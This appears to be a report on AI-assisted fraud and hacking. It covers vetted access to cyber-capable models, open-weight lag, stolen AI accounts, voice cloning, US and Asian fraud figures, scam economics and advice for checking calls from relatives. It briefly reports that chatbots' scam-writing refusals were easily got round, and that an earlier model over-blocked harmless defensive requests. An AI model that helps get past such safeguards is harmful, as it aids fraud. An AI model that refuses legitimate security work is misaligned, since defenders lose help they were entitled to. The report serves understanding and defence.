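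Anthropic still used this arrangement for its newest models in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8's own safeguards therefore matter too, since even its predecessor did fairly well on AISI's expert hacking tasks.

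Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Anthropic's large business customers can use it without joining the programme, but only inside a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes. This lets these customers look for flaws in their code without getting a general-purpose hacking agent.

Strict filters also block legitimate work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the requests that only Fable 5.1 blocked must have been harmless, and many defenders had been losing access to the better model unnecessarily.

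OpenAI started its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April it was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). With that many people, thieves are likely to target some accounts. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires legal declarations about their work. Since September it has also required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

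Access to OpenAI's strongest hacking tools has narrowed as the models have improved. In November the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that helped researchers find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that only selected partners and trusted defenders can use it at first. At launch, OpenAI planned to let only the smaller Daybreak Red group use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

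Testers have found ways around such safeguards. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, after US export controls, with a new filter that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique that prompted the controls (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

### How far behind are open-weight models?

None of this vetting applies to an open-weight model. Once someone has downloaded the model, its maker can't monitor them, ban them or take it back, and the user can often undo its refusal training.

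The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so the only remaining protection is the time they take to match them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also used cyber ranges such as The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company.

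| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. Both models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks, but AISI gives the long-attack results less weight because it has only a few cyber ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

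Their safeguards made little difference. AISI reports that they barely hindered its tests.

Price is another attraction. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if the model sometimes fails by chance, but not if the attack requires a step it can't do.

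The biggest uncertainty is whether the delay will stay this short. The closed models in AISI's comparison all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better than their predecessors. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will improve as much.

An early test of this was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to make downloadable later that month. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

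Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, UK AISI and CAISI found that it never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code. The best closed models they compared it with reached it on about 20. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% in OpenAI's tests.

Tests of long operations suggest a shorter delay. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could solve any of its CyScenarioBench scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved at least one in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by mid-year. Irregular still found the best closed models more reliable over long operations.

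GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. Kimi K3's results on exploits suggest that it could take longer, but companies would be unwise to assume that they have years to prepare.

Most of the criminal use that investigators have documented so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. Part of the reason may be that closed models are better, but their makers can also see misuse that nobody would notice if an open model were running on a private computer.

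### Stolen and resold access

Criminals can also use a closed model through somebody else's account. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, an attacker breaks into an organisation's cloud systems and uses its AI services, leaving the victim with the bill. Help Net Security, citing Google's November findings, reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. In one attack, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the account owner's credentials stopped working.

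Criminals resell this access through underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers", at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. The upper end is well above the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which was about $2.30 per million tokens at public prices, although prices differ between models and between the text they read and the text they write. Some buyers are probably paying for anonymity or for a model without working safeguards.

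An attacker who steals an ordinary account still faces the model's refusals and filters. However, the theft hides the attacker's identity, which weakens account monitoring and bans. An account with vetted access would be much more useful to an attacker, which is why the security keys matter.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) who used stolen AI access keys in a campaign against several victims. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

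Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says people do this to Claude on an industrial scale, and that the copies can lack Claude's safeguards. It reports that the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data copiers could collect by 90–99%. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product.

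### Cloning a voice takes little more than an email address

Voice-cloning companies have mostly relied on users to be honest. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Four of the six services, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked researchers only to confirm, by ticking a box or something similar, that they had the right to clone the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the researchers easily used these four to clone voices from publicly accessible audio.

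The other two did slightly better. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) explains that Descript asked for a recording of someone reading a consent statement. This is better than a tick box, because a scammer with a clip from a holiday video doesn't have a recording of the person giving consent. But Consumer Reports found that users could easily get round it.

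To open an account, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address, according to Claburn in The Register. Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* notes that ElevenLabs was one of the few services that charged for cloning a voice. Even a small fee may help investigators trace the user, though a criminal may pay with a stolen card.

These findings are 21 months old, and some of the companies may have tightened their checks since. But in June 2026, The Straits Times' *'20 minutes of terror'* reported that a simple internet search turned up many cloning apps. Many were free, and some needed only seconds of audio.

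Even strict checks at every company would not prevent all misuse, because people can run some voice-cloning models on their own computers without asking a company for permission. For example, Resemble AI, one of the six companies in the Consumer Reports study, released a free voice-cloning model called Chatterbox in 2025 that anyone can download.

### Chatbots and scam messages

Safeguards against writing scams have been weak in published tests. The Reuters reporters who tested scam emails on older volunteers in 2025 got those emails from ordinary public chatbots. Some chatbots refused at first, but the reporters could usually get what they wanted with little effort. The researchers in the other writing experiments also got the scam messages they asked for.

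Newer models may refuse more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to requests for help with fraud, but gives no rate. Criminals have found earlier versions of ChatGPT useful. According to RUSI, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud and to impersonate the police.

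Scam messages are even harder for a chatbot to recognise than dangerous requests about software. A request to write an exploit at least describes an attack, but a text from a son who has lost his phone looks like thousands of genuine ones. The harm depends on who sends it, which the chatbot can't determine. A filter strict enough to block every such message would also block help with ordinary family texts.

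### Why hacking is the hardest of the three to get

Expert hacking is the most restricted of these capabilities because only a few models have it, and their makers control who gets the versions with fewer safeguards. Someone without access can wait for an open-weight model that is equally capable, but would still need to set up an agent and find a target it can hack. Free tools such as ARTEX have made that easier.

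Vetting and a delay of several months do little to stop impersonation, because impersonation doesn't need the newest models. Cheap or free software can already copy a voice, and a small open-weight model produced the best imitations in the chat experiment by Shi and colleagues. A scammer will probably find it harder to get the right recording, phone number and family details than to get the AI.

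## What this means for fraud: reported losses and the scammer's costs

Scams that imitate a relative's voice make up a very small part of reported fraud in the official American figures, even though cloning a voice takes little more than an email address.

The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of them, with reported losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints IC3 received in 2025 and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

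### Most of the money went into fake investments

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses | Share of all losses to this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
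| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

These are the largest types by money lost, plus extortion, which had the second-highest number of complaints. Every complaint should have exactly one type, but the rows in the FBI's full breakdown add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, so about 8,900 complaints and $95 million are missing.

The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud accounts for most of that difference. Its victims lost about $145,000 each, while the other types in the breakdown averaged about $18,000.

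Distress scams cost victims just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI total. That figure may overstate the role of voice clones, because the FBI's wording doesn't make clear whether AI was used in every one of these scams. Criminals posing as government officials, with or without AI, took about 160 times as much.

People aged 60 and over lost $352 million in cases that mentioned AI. That is 39% of the losses in those cases, close to their 37% share of all reported losses, so AI doesn't seem to have shifted losses towards older people. They filed only 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI, though, and lost about $112,000 per complaint.

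### Why the count could be too low or too high

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. Many victims never report a fraud, and an FTC official said reported losses were just a fraction of the real ones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC also collects reports from other government agencies, so its total probably overlaps with the FBI's and the two shouldn't be added together.

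The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the complaint refers to AI, so it misses cases in which the victim didn't notice the AI. According to a study summarised by the blog Frank on Fraud (2025), scam workers use language models to polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages the workers don't speak, and write replies that take account of the whole chat so far. A victim might notice that the scammer wrote well, but wouldn't notice that a language model was involved.

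The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud, where victims mentioned AI in cases worth $632 million out of more than $8 billion. It takes the gap as a sign that many people don't realise how much AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of the scams hadn't used AI.

The $893 million is a minimum only if AI played a part in every case counted, and there are good reasons to doubt that, although SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". A parent who has read about voice cloning may assume that a sobbing stranger was a clone. Victims of a fake investment site may mention AI only because the site advertised AI-powered trading. Since investment fraud makes up about 70% of the total, such reports could inflate it a lot. The FBI also counts the whole loss even if a model only corrected the scammer's grammar and the victim would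 have paid anyway.

The $893 million is therefore the amount lost in cases where someone mentioned AI. It could be well above or well below the amount lost because of AI.

Reported losses from distress scams are so small that even a large undercount wouldn't make these scams a leading type of fraud. If the true losses were 20 times higher, they would come to about $100 million. That is an eighth of what people reported losing to fake government officials, and those losses are surely under-reported too.

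### Hong Kong's count was zero

Hong Kong's police recorded 11,565 technology crimes between January and May 2026, with losses of HK$2.07 billion (about US$265 million). None was a deepfake-related scam, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026).

Criminals in Hong Kong can get the same software as criminals elsewhere, so the difference between Hong Kong's figures and the FBI's thousands of cases probably has more to do with how the two forces count. The FBI counts cases that merely mention AI, while a police force that requires evidence of a deepfake will count far fewer.

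A single case can also greatly change the fraud figures for a small territory. In 2025 a merchant buying cryptocurrency equipment received WhatsApp voice messages that seemed to come from the seller's financial manager. He followed the instructions and lost HK$145 million, or nearly US$19 million, as Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. Police described it as a deepfake of someone the victim knew, and it was the largest fraud of the year's first nine months, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. The loss was more than three times what Americans reported losing to distress scams in the whole year.

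Singapore has a more useful count because its police track "fake friend call" scams, in which the caller poses as someone the victim knows. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* lists 4,179 cases, with an average loss of S$3,263 (roughly US$2,400). The force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that both cases and losses fell significantly in 2025, and its *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that cases fell significantly again in the first half of 2026.

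The police cautiously credit their anti-scam measures and public education for the broader fall in scams. Some of the remaining callers may still benefit from voice clones. But if AI has made this kind of fraud easier in Singapore, the effect has so far been too small to outweigh whatever is reducing it.

Total scam losses also fell in 2025, by 17.9% in Singapore and 11.3% in Hong Kong. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* puts the Hong Kong total at about HK$8.1 billion. Losses reported to the FBI, however, rose by 26%. Scammers in all three places have access to much the same AI, so the American rise is weak evidence that AI is driving fraud.

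### Where "$40 billion by 2027" comes from

Articles about AI fraud often cite a forecast that it will cost Americans $40 billion a year by 2027. Auto Finance News, for example, describes losses "tied to gen AI" as rising from $12.3 billion in 2023 to that level.

The forecast comes from Deloitte, a firm that advises banks. Its starting point of $12.3 billion can't be a measure of AI fraud, because all losses reported to the FBI in 2023 came to $12.5 billion. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics for how much generative AI might increase it, then assumed a growth rate for each type based on past trends and the views of its own fraud specialists. The $40 billion is therefore a projection of fraud in general, with an allowance for AI.

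Deloitte also modeled several scenarios. Biometric Update reported that the conservative one reached about $22 billion, but the higher number became the headline. Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% a year would raise $12.3 billion to only about $37 billion by 2027.

The $40 billion forecast has done well so far as a forecast of all fraud. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion would give $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI's total was $20.9 billion. But only 4.3% of that total came from complaints that mentioned AI. Even if losses reached $40 billion on schedule, we could learn little from that total about how much AI had added.

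Percentage increases without a starting number deserve the same suspicion. Deloitte repeats a finding that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700% in 2023, which could mean an increase from 1 incident to 8.

### The scammer's arithmetic

Loss statistics describe last year's fraud. Whether AI voice scams will spread depends more on whether they pay:

$$\text{profit per hour} = \text{calls per hour} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{average takings} - \text{costs per hour}$$

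Wages are usually the largest cost of using human callers. Heiding and colleagues, who ran the survey of 4,100 people on recorded scam calls, estimated that a human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour. Of the six AI systems they tested, three would also lose money and three would make $1 to $3 an hour.

They then added the cost of building the system, assuming 260 hours of work (five hours a week for a year) at $62 an hour, the average US wage for a machine-learning engineer. That comes to $16,120.

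| Caller | Profit per hour | Days of non-stop calling to recover $16,120 |
|---|---|---|
| Human at US wages | −$27 | Never |
| Llama, OpenAI or Play.AI | Below zero | Never |
| Sesame | About $1.03 | 655 |
| Gemini | About $2.38 | 282 |
| ElevenLabs | About $2.97 | 226 |

The hourly profits for the last three equal $16,120 divided by the number of hours in those days, so the estimate assumes a single phone line running day and night. Few people answer the phone in the middle of the night, and at ten hours of calling a day, even the ElevenLabs system would take about a year and a half to pay for itself.

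But software can make many calls at once. With 100 simultaneous calls and the same profit on each, the three systems would recover their costs in two to seven days and then make roughly $100 to $300 an hour. Because a criminal can copy the software, even a profit of $1 an hour per line, a poor wage for a person, can be a good return. The practical limits are more likely to be networks blocking the phone numbers and the supply of people who pick up.

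The development cost is probably too high as well. The same 260 hours and $62 wage appear in an earlier version of the team's email experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Criminals can now buy ready-made kits such as Balonx, and coding agents have made building a system from scratch much quicker.

### Cheap labour still competes with AI

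The human caller's $27 hourly loss depends heavily on the wage assumed for the scammer. The email study used the average US wage of $34.55 an hour as what a scammer could earn in an ordinary job. If the voice study used about the same figure, a human caller would bring in roughly $7.50 an hour before subtracting that wage. The caller would then make a profit of about $2 an hour at the Russian average wage of $5.47, which the email study used for scammers abroad. At a wage of $2 an hour, the profit would be about $5.50, more than that of any of the AI systems.

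This reconstruction fits Heiding's comment that a worker in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects that to change in the coming years. Some gangs pay even less. The FBI reports that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia use victims of human trafficking as forced labour in cryptocurrency investment scams. Such a gang has little reason to replace its workers with a voice agent, but good reason to give them a language model for translation.

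Emails are different, because a tool can write and send them far faster than anyone can hold a conversation. The email study allowed one minute of human time per AI email and 30 minutes for one by an expert. It assumed that each successful scam brought in $136, an industry estimate. For the share of clicks that lead to a payment, the researchers used low, typical and high rates from online marketing:

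| Clicks that lead to a payment | AI emails, profit per hour at US wages | Expert emails, profit per hour at US wages | Emails needed to recover $16,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$11 | −$34 | 54,123 |
| 2.35% | $66 | −$31 | 10,213 |
| 7.9% | $310 | −$23 | 2,859 |

The last column is for AI emails and uses the lower wage abroad. AI beats the human experts in every row, but varying a single unknown within its plausible range changes the result from a loss to a very good income. The researchers also left out the time a scammer spends turning a click into money, so they consider their profit estimates too high.

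The average amount stolen per victim matters just as much for scam calls. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an automated system whose calls cost about 39 cents each, 72% of which is for the ElevenLabs voice. If a successful call brought in $136, about one call in 350 would have to succeed to cover the cost. If it brought in about US$2,400, the average loss in Singapore's fake-friend scams, about one in 6,000 would be enough.

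At these prices, a voice scam can fail almost every time and still cover the cost of its calls, even though the scams people report to the police are probably larger than average and a gang also has to move the money without getting caught. How often such calls succeed is unknown.

### What a stolen account gives an impersonator

A scammer posing as a relative needs to know about the family and reach them through a channel they trust. A stolen messaging account can provide both. It contains a list of contacts, some perhaps saved as "Mum" or "Dad", and may contain years of messages that show how the owner writes to each of them. Voice messages in the chats can serve as samples for a voice clone. Anything the thief sends appears under the owner's name, in the same chat as the family's real messages.

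Hong Kong recorded 2,020 hijackings of messaging accounts in the first seven months of 2026, up 154% on a year earlier, with losses of HK$150 million (about US$19 million). The Standard's *WhatsApp hijacking cases surge 154 to 2020* reports that most of the hijackings began with a phishing message, supposedly from WhatsApp's service centre, warning that the account faced suspension. In one case, a financial manager at an investment company transferred HK$12.2 million on instructions from his supervisor's hijacked account, and the thieves may not have needed any impersonation beyond using that account.

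In another case, a businessman lost more than HK$10 million (about US$1.3 million) after receiving a deepfake voice message that imitated his father. Almost no other documented case is as close to the scam that families fear. If the message came from the father's own account, the familiar voice and chat could have reassured the son. A recorded message also lets the scammer avoid a live conversation, though it leaves evidence for investigators to examine.

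The case doesn't necessarily contradict Hong Kong's count of zero deepfake scams. It may have happened in June or July, after the count ended in May, or the police may have filed it as account theft.

None of these hijackings required the skill that AISI measured on Zero Energy. A thief doesn't need it when a person types a login code into a fake page. AI-driven intrusions could add to the problem by supplying personal facts in bulk. A gang that steals millions of customer records, as the one in South Korea did mostly with ARTEX, can use a language model to sort them. So far, though, public accounts of those intrusions don't connect them to scams that impersonate relatives.

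Criminals can also use impersonation to break into accounts. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers, with losses of $360 million. It has warned about criminals who pose as a bank's support staff to get into customers' accounts. In a SIM swap, the criminal deceives a mobile phone company into moving someone's number to a different phone. If this happens to a relative, calls to their usual number reach the criminal. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps, with losses of $17 million.

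## How to check a call or message from a relative

The safest way to check a worrying call is to contact your relative by a route that the caller didn't choose. American consumer and law-enforcement agencies give broadly similar advice, which comes down to seven steps:

1. Don't try to judge the voice.
2. End the call.
3. Ring your relative on a number you already have.
4. If they don't answer, reach someone who is with them.
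5. Use an agreed code word, or ask something only they would know.
6. Refuse to keep the call secret or to pay in an unusual way.
7. If money has already gone, call your bank at once and report the fraud.

This procedure is based mostly on expert advice, and every step can fail. Nobody seems to have tested it in a trial, or even checked whether families with a code word lose less money than families without one.

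### The voice and the story

The FTC and FBI give conflicting advice on judging a caller by voice. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* tells people not to trust the voice, even if it sounds like a relative. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) tells them to listen closely to tone and word choice, but also says that a clone can sound nearly identical. The listening tests support the FTC's advice. A voice that sounds wrong isn't proof of fraud either, since most such calls are genuine.

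You may learn more from what the caller says than from how they sound. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man who wrote on X that a caller with his wife's voice had asked for a credit card to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He thought the voice sounded slightly off, but said he would otherwise have believed it. He didn't record the call, so nobody can check his account, but it is a reminder that a scammer can ask for something ordinary.

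It's safer to let the caller provide the details. The National Cybersecurity Alliance describes callers who open with "It's your grandson" and wait for the grandparent to supply a name.

### Hang up and ring back

Caller-ID spoofing changes the number on your screen, but it doesn't redirect the calls you make. If you dial your son's usual number, you will normally reach his phone, even if a scammer has just used that number to call you. Calling back is the most reliable step because it doesn't depend on whether you can tell a cloned voice from a real one.

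Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a case in which calling the relative directly would have exposed the scam. In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help. A man said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she finally called her daughter, who was at work, her daughter answered right away, CNN reports.

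Hanging up is hard when the caller says that doing so will put your child in danger. The man ordered Del Mastro not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. If someone is with you, they can call your relative while you stay on the line. If you are alone, you can text your relative while the caller talks.

Calling back can also fail if a criminal controls the account or number you use. If a suspicious message came through WhatsApp, a reply or call there may reach the criminal, so an ordinary phone call is safer. If the criminal has taken over your relative's number through a SIM swap, even an ordinary call reaches the criminal, and you need to speak to someone else who knows where your relative is. If a message says your daughter has a new number, you can check by calling the old one.

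### Does a familiar number make people comply?

In the best experiment on this, a 2019 study, Tu and colleagues made automated scam calls to 3,000 work phones at an American university, asking people to enter the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. To estimate how many people they had tricked, they counted those who entered digits, except those who later said the call hadn't convinced them.

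The results for spoofed caller ID are much weaker than the abstract's claim of a significant effect. Two versions of the call made the same threat to withhold pay, but one also displayed a caller name, "W-2 Administration", an invented department named after a tax form. An estimated 10.3% of recipients fell for that version, compared with 7.0% for the version without a name. With 300 phones in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 8 percentage points, so the name may have made no difference.

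The researchers also avoided faking a real number, for legal and ethical reasons. Instead, they had the university add the invented department to its phone directory. An unfamiliar department's name is a poor test of how people react to seeing "Mum" on their screen.

Who the caller claimed to be mattered more. Calls supposedly from the university tricked 6.5% of recipients, while similar calls supposedly from the tax office tricked 0.5%. The university calls also used a local area code, which could explain part of the gap, but a tax call with a local code still tricked only 2%. These are shares of all phones called, and most calls went to voicemail, so the rates among people who picked up must have been higher.

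Adam Doupé, one of the researchers, said in ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) that people can't trust caller ID. That is good advice regardless of the experiment's results.

### When your relative doesn't answer

The FTC advises calling another relative or friend, even if the caller told you to keep the matter secret. The most useful person to call is someone who can see your relative, such as a flatmate or colleague, because another relative may know no more than you do.

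If the caller claims to be a police officer or a doctor, you can check by looking up the station or hospital yourself and calling its main number. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends the same check for callers who claim to be from a bank or other organisation.

Calling your relative to check doesn't work if nobody picks up, perhaps because it is the middle of the night. People miss calls all the time, and a scammer may know from social media that your daughter is on a flight, so an unanswered call doesn't confirm the story, even if it seems to. It helps to save the number of someone who lives or works with each close relative before you need it.

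### Code words and personal questions

A code word is a word or phrase that the family agrees on in advance. It works only if an impostor can't find it. If the family writes it in a group chat, anyone who hijacks one of the accounts can read it. A scammer can also trick one relative into revealing the word and then use it on another, so the person who receives the call or message should never say it first.

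A frightened relative may forget the word. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of urgent calls are fake, that real relatives remember the word 70% of the time, and that impostors know it 2% of the time. If the caller gives the right word, the chance that the call is fake falls to

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.70} \approx 3\%$$

If the caller can't give the code word, the chance that they are an impostor rises to only about 77% (0.98 ÷ 1.28), so nearly one in four of those callers is your relative. A missing code word is therefore a reason to ring back rather than ignore the call. KRCU Public Radio's *AI Grandparent & Emergency Scams* gives this advice. An expert quoted by Michigan Public (2024) recommends ringing back even after asking for the word.

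If you have no code word, you can ask a personal question. The best-known example comes from the carmaker Ferrari, where an executive received WhatsApp messages in July 2024 that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and discussed a secret acquisition. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* reports that the messages came from an unfamiliar number and urged him to sign a confidentiality agreement at once.

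A caller who sounded like Ferrari's CEO, Benedetto Vigna, told an executive that he was using a different number because the deal was confidential, according to ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*. The executive noticed a slight mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

Fortune (2024) attributes this account to unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment. A single success doesn't show how often such questions work. But the question was a good one because its answer was recent, specific and unlikely to be online.

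The FTC suggests asking "What kind of dog do you have?" or where the person spent last Thanksgiving, but social media could reveal both answers. Someone who has hijacked your relative's messages can look up much more. Asking about something you said to each other in person is safer, though a genuine relative may not remember it. In many distress scams, you won't get the chance to ask because the "relative" speaks only briefly.

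### Secrecy, payment and what to do if money has gone

A demand for secrecy keeps you away from the people who could expose the lie. Scammers also prefer payments that are hard to reverse, such as the wire transfers, cryptocurrency, payment apps and gift cards listed by the FTC. Refusing these won't stop every scam, because many families use payment apps to send each other money, and the caller in the petrol story wanted an ordinary credit card.

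Your bank may not stop the payment. The FTC links to an article titled "Will your bank or investment fund stop a transfer to a scammer? Probably not". A payment may not look suspicious to a bank if the customer makes it from their own account and confirms it when asked. Del Mastro sent her money from several locations, which may have made each transfer look less unusual. Banks do sometimes hold a transfer that looks suspicious, and even an hour's delay could give you time to reach your relative.

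Anyone who has paid a scammer should call their bank or the payment company immediately. They may not get the money back, but the FTC says their chances are better the sooner they act. The next step is to report the fraud. The FBI asks American victims for the date, amount and type of payment, the receiving account, the phone numbers or profiles the scammer used, and a description of what happened.

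People who report a scam can be targeted again. In a July 2026 alert, the FBI described copies of its complaint website and fake agents who contact victims and offer to recover their money. One fake site collected only a name, contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost, then displayed a promise that someone would be in touch. It is safer to type the complaint site's official address yourself and not to pay anyone who offers to get your money back.

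### What phone networks can verify

In the United States, phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make caller ID harder to fake. The company that puts a call onto the network adds a digital signature and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number, and a C generally means it can't vouch for either. The company that delivers the call checks the signature, and some phones then show a tick for an A.

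That tick applies to the phone number, not to the person speaking, as the US Federal Communications Commission's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) explains. A scammer who calls from a number they legitimately control can still get an A, the highest caller ID rating.

Companies also give calls the wrong grades. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B. In another case, a company gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played a fake recording of then-President Joe Biden. The FCC proposed stricter rules in May.

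Many calls arrive without a signature, partly because the system doesn't work on older networks. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls to its customers were signed and 33.8% had an A rating. TNS (2026) found that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones was. Both firms sell services to phone companies.

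The grades are somewhat informative. In TransNexus' data, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls (automated calls), compared with 3.2% of all calls. But two thirds of calls had no A, so you can infer very little from a missing tick.

### What your own phone can detect

Since June 2026, some Android phones have been able to check whether a saved contact is really calling. Help Net Security's *New Android feature promises to spot deepfake scam calls* (2026) explains that when your mother calls, her phone also sends yours a silent, encrypted signal. If the signal is missing, your phone queries hers. If her phone replies that it isn't making a call, your phone shows a warning.

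This method doesn't depend on the caller's voice, so a better voice clone can't defeat it. But both people need Google's phone app, Android 12 or later, and the messaging standard RCS turned on, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Real-Time Fake Call Detection On Android*. It can't help if the call comes from an unfamiliar number, like the one Del Mastro received, or if a criminal has your mother's phone.

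Google's Scam Detection analyses what a caller says and warns you about patterns typical of fraud. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says the feature is off by default and never runs on calls with your contacts. So it could catch a fake lawyer calling from an unknown number, but probably not a scammer who spoofs your son's saved number. Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns that the feature doesn't catch every scam.

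*Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes further protections that Google added in October. The call protections are aimed at fake banks, not fake relatives.

### An example call, from first ring to resolution

Suppose your phone rings one evening and shows the name of your grandson, Sam. A crying voice says he has crashed the car and hurt someone. Then a man who says he is Sam's lawyer asks you to send £3,000 within the hour and not to upset Sam's parents by telling them.

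Your phone shows no warning, but Android's check couldn't have worked because Sam has an iPhone. You ask to speak to Sam again and ask him for the family code word. He sobs that he can't think. That might be true, so you don't argue. You say you'll call back, then hang up.

At 7.44 you dial Sam's number from your contacts, and he doesn't answer. Two minutes later your phone rings and shows his name again. You can't tell from the screen whether Sam is returning your call or the scammer is trying a second time, so you let it ring, then dial Sam's number yourself. He still doesn't answer.

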